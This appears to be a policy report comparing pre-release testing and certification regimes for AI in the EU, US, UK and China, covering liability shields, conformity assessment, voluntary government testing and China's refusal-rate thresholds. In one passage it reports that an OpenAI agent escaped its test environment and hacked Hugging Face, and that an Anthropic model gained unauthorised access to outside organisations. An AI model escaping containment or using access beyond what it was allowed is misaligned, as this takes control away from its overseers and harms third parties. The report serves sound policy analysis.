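Some American proposals would give AI developers similar legal protection in return for an outside assessment. The original version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had private bodies designated by the state's attorney general certify models. A developer sued over an injury could have used the model's certificate as a defence. The bill did not pass that year.

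Supporters argue that a liability shield would persuade companies to volunteer for testing that the law does not require. UL's mark spread because insurers and retailers had money at stake, and protection from lawsuits would give AI developers a financial reason too. Developers would also know in advance what standard of care they must meet, instead of waiting for juries in different states to reach different answers about the same model. Small developers might benefit most, since one large verdict could bankrupt them.

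Opponents reply that developers would look for the most lenient certifier and would have less reason to fix dangers that appear after certification. Fewer lawsuits would also make fewer internal documents public. The quality of the tests is also a problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes benefits of outside assessment, but also describes how notoriously difficult it is to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

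The opponents of a complete shield have the better case. The catheter's maker gained its protection after a detailed federal review of one device for stated uses, whereas a certificate for a general-purpose model would cover far more uses with much less evidence. In the school example, a shield might also protect the wrong company. The laboratory could rely on its certificate for the original model, leaving the girl to sue a start-up whose fine-tuned version nobody had certified.

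A weaker form of protection would keep more of the developer's incentive to be careful. A certificate could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence. Sharkey suggests another limit based on the FDA's experience, that a lawsuit should go ahead if it reveals a risk the regulator did not consider when it approved the product.

In 1986, Congress also limited lawsuits against the manufacturers of common childhood vaccines, but it let injured people claim first from a federal fund, which a small tax on each dose pays for. The fund uses an official table of recognised injuries and the time within which each must appear. A similar fund for chatbots would need a comparable list, but deciding whether an app or something else in a teenager's life had caused an eating disorder would be much harder.

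## What the EU AI Act requires before release

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, only AI systems classed as high-risk follow a procedure much like the one for consumer products such as air fryers and toys. The Act sets essential requirements for these systems, leaves the detail to harmonised standards, and requires a declaration of conformity and a CE mark. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by risk, and Parliament and the Council of national governments later added a chapter on these models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from its research service.

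The EU AI Act will soon require companies to put a CE mark on a tool that ranks job applicants before selling it, but developers can release the model inside the tool without one.

### What counts as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or because of what it is used for. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out both grounds.

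To qualify by the product route, an AI system must be a product covered by certain EU laws, such as those on toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices, or a safety component of one. The law covering the product must also require third-party conformity assessment. Software that looks for tumours in X-rays will usually qualify, because it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body.

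In July 2026 the EU narrowed this route. AI no longer counts as a safety component if it serves only convenience, user assistance or better performance and has no bearing on safety, but it still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety. The talking teddy bear is a hard case. Its maker would argue that the chatbot is there to entertain, but a chatbot that teaches a child to light matches has arguably failed in a dangerous way. If the authorities agreed that the failure was dangerous, and the bear needed assessment by a notified body because no standard covered its conversations, its AI would be high-risk.

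The other route is through a list of uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Only particular uses in each area count, such as marking exams, filtering job applications or judging whether someone can repay a loan. A provider can decide that its system falls outside the rules even though its use is on the list, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents into categories. The provider must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but nobody has to approve the decision first. Providers cannot use this exception for systems that profile people.

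Most chatbots are not high-risk by either route. A text-only companion app like the one in the school example does not admit pupils, mark their work or watch them during exams, so it is not high-risk even though a school uses it. Its provider must make sure users know they are talking to an AI and avoid the practices the Act bans.

One of those bans now resembles a safety requirement. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put an AI system on the EU market if it foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and lacks reasonable safeguards against this. The provider of an image generator can hardly know whether its safeguards work without testing them, but the Act lets it do all the testing itself.

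### Who checks a high-risk system

For seven of the eight high-risk areas the Act lists, the provider assesses its own system and signs off on the result. Software that decides who gets a job interview or a loan therefore needs no outside examiner. The Act's preamble gives the reason that certifiers have limited experience outside product safety, and presents self-assessment as a choice for the Act's early years.

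The exception is biometric systems, which identify people at a distance, sort them into categories by their physical features, or infer their emotions from a face or voice. The provider may assess such a system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, that cover the requirements. Otherwise a notified body must assess it. If the police or immigration authorities are going to use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

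AI in a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law, so the examiner of a medical device, for example, checks the AI requirements at the same time. Some product laws, such as the one for toys, let a manufacturer declare its own product compliant if it has followed standards. For products with high-risk AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for such AI. Under the same article, adding AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use a notified body, but this provision has little practical effect until a full set of AI standards exists.

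The amendment also gives the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, a role in certification. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for that assessment. It must give the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf and which the provider pays directly. The rule will rarely apply to chatbots, for which campaigners want a similar independent check, because it generally excludes AI in regulated products, and among the listed uses only biometric systems ever need a notified body. A typical case would be a company selling an emotion-recognition tool built on its own model.

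### From risk management to the CE mark

Suppose a start-up wants to sell software that ranks job applicants once the rules apply. Its assessment would run as follows:

1. It identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as marking down women who have taken maternity leave, and reduces them until it judges what remains acceptable.
2. It checks that its training and test data are relevant and representative enough, and looks for bias in them.
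3. It tests the software against measures and thresholds that it chose beforehand.
4. It builds in automatic logs and a way for a person to oversee the ranking and overrule it, and makes the software suitably accurate and secure.
5. It writes instructions for employers, compiles a technical file and sets up a quality management system.
6. It checks the file and the quality system against the Act's requirements, and signs an EU declaration of conformity.
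7. It adds a CE mark, in digital form if the product is only software, and registers the system in the EU database.

The start-up sets the thresholds in the third step itself. The Act requires them to suit the software's purpose, but does not specify how many good candidates the software may wrongly reject or how large a gap between men and women is tolerable. Standards could supply these figures, or at least a method for choosing them. Without standards, two competitors could test the same kind of software, set different limits and both declare conformity.

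If the start-up builds on another company's model, it needs information that only that company has. Once the rules for listed uses apply, the Act will require a written agreement in which the supplier promises to provide the information and technical access the start-up needs to comply. The July amendment added a fine for suppliers that break this duty. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will also have to hand over documentation, explain known weaknesses and allow testing, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk use of its system. A chatbot company could rule out such use in its standard terms.

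### The new dates

None of the assessment duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. Parliament approved a delay on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved it on 29 June. The amending regulation was signed on 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline.

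| Kind of AI | Example | Who decides that it can go on sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed use, except biometrics | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider, by declaration | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics | An emotion-recognition tool | The provider if standards cover it; otherwise a notified body or an authority must certify it | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety-related AI in a regulated product | Software that looks for tumours | Whoever decides under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |
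| Safety-related AI in machinery | A robot's system for avoiding workers | Whoever decides under machinery law | AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The most capable chatbot models | The provider | 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

Machinery has its own row because the amendment took it out of the ordinary product route. Manufacturers of industrial machines had faced two overlapping laws, the AI Act and the 2023 Machinery Regulation, but will now mainly follow the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation. These must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's and apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of a robot arm that uses AI to stop when a worker comes close will therefore still have to address risk management, data and human oversight, but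 within the procedure it already uses for the rest of the robot. Until machinery standards for AI exist, the maker can rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties on documentation and copyright. Only providers whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them for danger. The Act defines these as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP meets this definition. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk despite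 passing the threshold.

The provider of such a model must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not require anyone outside the company to do the evaluation. No developer needs a certificate or the AI Office's permission to release a general-purpose model in the EU.

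A voluntary code does include a rule on outside testers. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out commitments that a developer can sign to help show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission, this chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Signatories must examine at least four risks before release: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and people losing control of the model.

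Signatories must have both their own staff and qualified, independent evaluators test the model for these risks. The independent evaluators need enough time and adequate access, which may include a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days would suit most tests.

The rule has two exceptions. A developer need not use outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise it. These conditions fall short of proof, although the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, summarises the exception as covering a model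 "already proven comparably safe". The reference model can be one that went on the market before the code appeared in July 2025, so it may never have had an outside evaluation. The exception makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It should not help a developer whose new flagship is plainly more capable than any earlier model.

The other exception applies when a developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The developer must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It may then release the model, whereas an American toy maker that cannot find an accepted laboratory has to wait. The exception is understandable while few organisations can do this work, but it weakens the developer's incentive to help more of them get started.

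Even when outsiders test the model, they don't decide whether it goes on sale. The developer defines its own levels of risk, adds a safety margin and decides whether the result is acceptable. Under the code, it may not proceed if it finds the result unacceptable. A notified body can block the sale of a dangerous gas hob by refusing to certify it, but an evaluator who finds a model dangerous can only report this and rely on the developer or the AI Office to act.

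The developer sends the AI Office a report by the day of release. The report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable, describe the test results and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It must also include any available reports from the outside evaluators, or justify their absence. If the AI Office believes that the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days after release, as long as an interim version explains the decision to release the model.

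Developers do not have to sign the code. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of doing so, which need not involve outside evaluators.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

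The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to reduce a risk. In extreme cases, a Commission spokesman said in September, it can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission may evaluate models before release as well as after it. The Commission does not have to do so, however, and a developer can release a model without waiting to see whether it will.

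These are mostly market surveillance powers, similar to those that apply to an air fryer once it is on sale. Under the AI Act, the fines are larger and the regulator receives a safety report without having to request it.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, links the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model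 had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Office has nonetheless asked about external evaluation, which gives developers a reason to arrange it even where the law does not require it, but it began asking after the harm had occurred. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company's blog post, and urged the Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

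### Missing standards and examiners

The Act's product-style rules depend on harmonised standards, which are late. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to produce them by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard under the Act. The European Parliament and Council give the lack of standards as a main reason for delaying the high-risk rules, along with slow progress in setting up national authorities.

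The Commission has not even requested standards for general-purpose models, so developers have no standard that would give them a presumption of conformity. An air fryer manufacturer gets that presumption by following EN 60335. The amending regulation confirms that codes of practice do not create the presumption. A signatory can use the code of practice to explain how it complies, but the AI Office can still disagree.

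Examiners are also hard to put in place. EU countries can designate a notified body only for specified types of AI, and the EU did not adopt the list of types until July 2026. The amendment temporarily lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices assess the AI in those products too, if an authority has already checked the bodies' independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products begin to apply. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight national governments had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for enforcing the Act, as 高 reports from a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank.

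### Criticism of the delay

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the July changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo argues that the Act overregulates, that its requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the EU has only gained time without fixing either fault. The amendment did simplify the paperwork for smaller companies and remove some duplication with product law. But Raposo is right about the main requirements, because the start-up with the recruitment software will have to go through nearly the same seven steps in December 2027 as it would have in August 2026.

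When the Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, digital rights groups, including the network EDRi, attacked them as a retreat from protections that the EU had already promised. For 16 more months, the Act's rules on testing, data and human oversight will not protect applicants rejected by biased software, although discrimination and data protection law still apply.

The delay also matters after the rules begin, because high-risk systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. One lawful sale also exempts later copies of the same model. A provider can therefore avoid the assessment by launching in November 2027 and leaving the design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private employer could keep using the old software for as long as it works.

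The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards bodies are late again, either providers will have to work out for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data means, or the EU will have to postpone the rules a second time.

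## Pre-release testing rules in the United States, the United Kingdom and China

Of these three countries, only China requires a company to convince the government that its chatbot is safe before the public can use it. Developers in the United States and the UK let government experts test some of their most capable models before release, but no law requires them to. However, the American government has used export-control powers to force a company to withdraw two models.

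### Voluntary testing in Washington

No US federal law requires developers to test a general-purpose model before releasing it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, tests models under agreements with their developers. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They provided for access to major new models before and after release. CAISI cannot require a test or delay the release of a model that performs badly.

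Voluntary testing can still make a product safer. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI, an attacker who combined the flaws could have taken control of that computer about half the time, and the company fixed both within one business day. CAISI had seen the product before launch but found the flaws in the released version.

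President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Trump's own order of June 2026 invites companies to let the government test their models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this order as closely mirroring the Biden requirement, but the likeness is limited because Biden's rule was compulsory and covered tests that companies ran themselves.

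The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design the scheme. It is meant to work like this:

1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask about a model they are still building.
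3. The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose some of those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

The executive order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to partners, which may come weeks before its public release. A developer could therefore change the model between the government's review and the public launch. Some summaries, including PPC Land's and King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, count the 30 days back from public release instead.

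The order's test also covers only the danger from hacking, so a companion app that is bad at hacking would not count as a covered frontier model even if it encouraged a teenager to stop eating.

Under section 3(c), the scheme does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. The White House also denied that it was overseeing models. That level of interference would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to a social media post quoted by King & Spalding. In May, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026) had questioned whether the president had legal authority to require developers to submit to vetting, but found enough authority in existing law for voluntary tests through CAISI.

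Lawyers nevertheless expect developers to feel some pressure to take part. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* warns that a company that refuses could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. It also notes that the 30-day period replaced a planned 90 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release timetables.

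Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, goes further and calls the result a de facto licensing system. In October the administration still had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing those models with foreign governments. An air fryer manufacturer can buy EN 60335 and read the requirements its product must meet, but an AI developer outside the scheme cannot read a classified test.

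### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could take a model out of use without a licensing law. On 12 June, a letter issued under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it could not filter users by nationality in real time.

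Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technology to other countries. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if that person is in the United States. The letter therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

By 27 June the government had partly lifted the export ban and was deciding which companies could use the models. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) report in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that OpenAI had also agreed to let the administration screen the users of a new model. Addington (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* that the government lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic accepted additional safeguards, and that Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

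Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Hendrix (2026) compares the episode to a product recall in the title of *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, and treats the episode as more evidence that the United States needs a stable regulatory system.

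The effect was like that of a recall, since customers lost a product they were already using, but the procedure was quite different. A European authority that orders a company to withdraw an air fryer has to give its reasons, and the company can contest them. Commerce had published no safety requirement for Fable 5 to meet. Congress has also exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary rules on public consultation and court review of agencies, which makes them hard to challenge.

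Supporters of the action can point to its speed, since officials who learn that a model can break into hospital networks may not want to wait for Congress to create a regulator. But export controls restrict access to a model by nationality, and an American criminal can do as much harm with it as a foreign criminal. The same letter would also have achieved very little against a published open-weight model, because its developer no longer controls it, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

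### The September Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies promised technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. These promises are "morally binding" (Free Press Journal, 2026, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*), which means nobody can sue a company for breaking them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves.

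The White House published the Accord's first deadlines in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team monitoring model safety, an external auditor, and a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee.

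The Accord does not require a model to pass any test before release, and it sets no date by which auditors must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, release a new model the following week and receive the first audit report in the summer without breaking its promise. The company also chooses the auditor. The Accord may still change what companies do, because six competitors have publicly made the same promise and a missed deadline would be easy to spot.

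### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law by early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block the release of dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

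Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to drug regulation. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, so a delay at the regulator would delay the launch.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also let the government block a dangerous model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. This avoids rules that would be out of date within a year, but a developer could not tell from the law whether its model would be acceptable. The regulator would have no standard to apply either, as when a notified body assesses a new kind of toy.

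The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models still in training. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. The proposal is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months, during which several generations of models could come out.

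Any of the three would probably be challenged in court on free speech grounds. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights are speech, but advises legislators to build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. The MONITOR Act needs these protections most, and its sponsors could borrow the safeguards that the Supreme Court required for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland*.

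### California and New York

The binding American rules on advanced models come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

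These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The definition therefore excludes harm that a chatbot does to many people in separate incidents.

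By the time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how much it used outside evaluators, though it may report that it used none. It must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. State agencies don't have to test the model and cannot delay its release.

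A laboratory that finds its new model gives useful help to someone making a nerve agent can decide that its filters are good enough, publish a truthful summary and launch the model the same day without violating SB 53. If the filters fail, the summary will help investigators and lawyers, but it will not have stopped the release.

The Act's defenders see that as a reasonable first step. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better laws by having companies design and disclose their own safety practices while public bodies check their claims. The report concludes that this checking still needs work. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models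 and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

Much also depends on choices officials have yet to make, such as how detailed the frameworks should be and which incident reports deserve attention first. The Carnegie report's writers know the subject well, and some have since moved to organisations with a stake in it, including one to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the incident reports.

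SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that state legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the Act much closer to California's law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

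New York now intends to do some of the testing itself. Shanklin (2026), in *New York Will Independently Test AI Models*, reports that the state's research center will check AI companies' work. That would fix the biggest weakness in California's design, because a company's published summary is much more useful if an outsider has tried to reproduce the results. A bad result would not keep the model off the market, but it would give New York grounds to investigate the company and, if the state published it, would warn customers.

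### Britain's institute

In the UK, no law requires anyone to test a general-purpose model before release. The government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI, and it is probably the best-known public tester of models in the world. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament, it has tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and developers have changed models before deployment because of its findings. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's pre-release tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities.

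All of this depends on goodwill, because the institute cannot compel a company to share a model. In May 2024, a committee of MPs was already concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access for pre-release tests, according to WiredGov. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the arrangement has since come under threat. The unpublished American framework could add to that threat if it restricts what US companies may share with other governments.

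A letter from the US Commerce Department led to the withdrawal of Fable 5, and British users lost access overnight. No British minister had a general power to force a model's withdrawal. In July, MPs on the Commons science committee warned that UK scientists could lose access to foreign technology "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

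British regulators have some narrower powers. The Information Commissioner can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully, and the medicines regulator can act against software sold as a medical device if it doesn't meet the rules for devices. Neither power would help if the institute found that a new general-purpose model could plan a cyberattack on the electricity grid. The institute could tell the developer and the government, but the developer could still release the model.

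### The Commons committee's ten gaps

In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's framework:

1. no definition of acceptable harms and no risk thresholds;
2. no statutory power to obtain access to models;
3. no independent verification of safety claims;
4. too few controls on training, containment and the use of models inside a company before release;
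5. no safety evidence before release;
6. no compulsory reporting of incidents;
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment;
8. too few safeguards for releases that a developer cannot reverse, such as open weights;
9. inadequate liability and redress; and
10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

Access, verification, evidence and the power to stop a release depend on one another. A government that has access to a model but can't stop its release can only warn people, as the institute does today. A government that could stop releases but had no evidence would have to act on suspicion or wait for an incident, much as the US government seems to have done in June. Requiring developers to supply evidence achieves little unless somebody independent can check it, and the checker needs access to the model. All four also depend on closing the first gap, because the official with the power to stop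 a release needs to know how much risk is too much.

The committee points to the same weakness in voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that the institute sees a model before release, that a company discloses incidents, or that anything happens when the government and the developer assess a model differently. A power to stop a release matters most when they disagree in this way.

The report recommends measures for each gap and suggests that no single law would be enough. It sets out five approaches that could work together: targeted rules for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is broader than a testing duty, because a developer that had run every required test could still breach it if the model later caused harm that the developer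 should have prevented.

In July the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new oversight body to cover the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026).

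If the AI Security Institute were given those powers, companies might share less with it, since they show it unreleased models partly because it cannot punish them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. A separate regulator could make the decisions and leave the institute to do the science. But if companies knew the regulator would read the institute's findings, they would have much the same reason to be guarded, unless the law also required them to cooperate.

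Ministers have not promised a bill. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The government's tone changed on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs about a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute (2026). The institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this.

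In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a published transcript, Burnham put forward four principles: human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent verification, and AI for good. Under the third, independent experts would check whether developers are managing their risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories, an idea also found in the SAFE AI Act. Byrne replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its work, and asked whether the companies would accept the principles. Burnham answered that the principles came partly from conversations with the companies, some of which were asking for intervention.

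He wants an agreement at the G20 in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. An international agreement would handle models from American and Chinese developers better than a British law could alone, but it would need the consent of Washington and Beijing. Even with an agreement, testing would leave some safety questions open. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

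### China's filing system

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before the launch of any service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, interprets this category to include almost any chatbot open to the public.

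A company that wants to launch a chatbot in Shanghai would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It assesses its own training data, model and safeguards, or hires an outside body to do so.
2. It sends the assessment to the Shanghai office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its test questions, a list of blocked keywords and access to the service.
3. The local office reviews the documents and tries out the chatbot, and it can ask for changes.
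4. The national office makes the final decision.
5. The company launches the service and displays its filing number.

Chinese law calls this a filing rather than a licence, but in practice it works like pre-market approval, because a company cannot lawfully open the chatbot to the public until the authorities accept its filing. The process often takes months. By the end of 2024, the authorities had accepted filings for 302 services. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model, without training it further, normally needs only a simpler local registration.

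Chinese authorities also define what counts as a pass. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set out the details, and a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has used the same basic method since November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators judge filings by it, so companies treat it as compulsory.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violation of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31. It also needs at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse to answer, and at least 500 that sound sensitive but deserve an answer. The main thresholds are:

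| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the chatbot's answers for unsafe content | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | It refuses no more than 5% |
| People check the training data | 4,000 samples | At least 96% acceptable |

The EU's AI Act does not include figures like these. In the third test, a chatbot may wrongly refuse no more than 15 of 300 sampled ordinary questions. This test is a good idea that other countries could copy, because a chatbot could pass the second test by refusing everything.

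A chatbot can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still meet the first threshold, and a mild insult counts the same as instructions for a bomb. The company writes its own question bank, so it can train the chatbot on similar questions, which is one reason the authorities' own tests matter.

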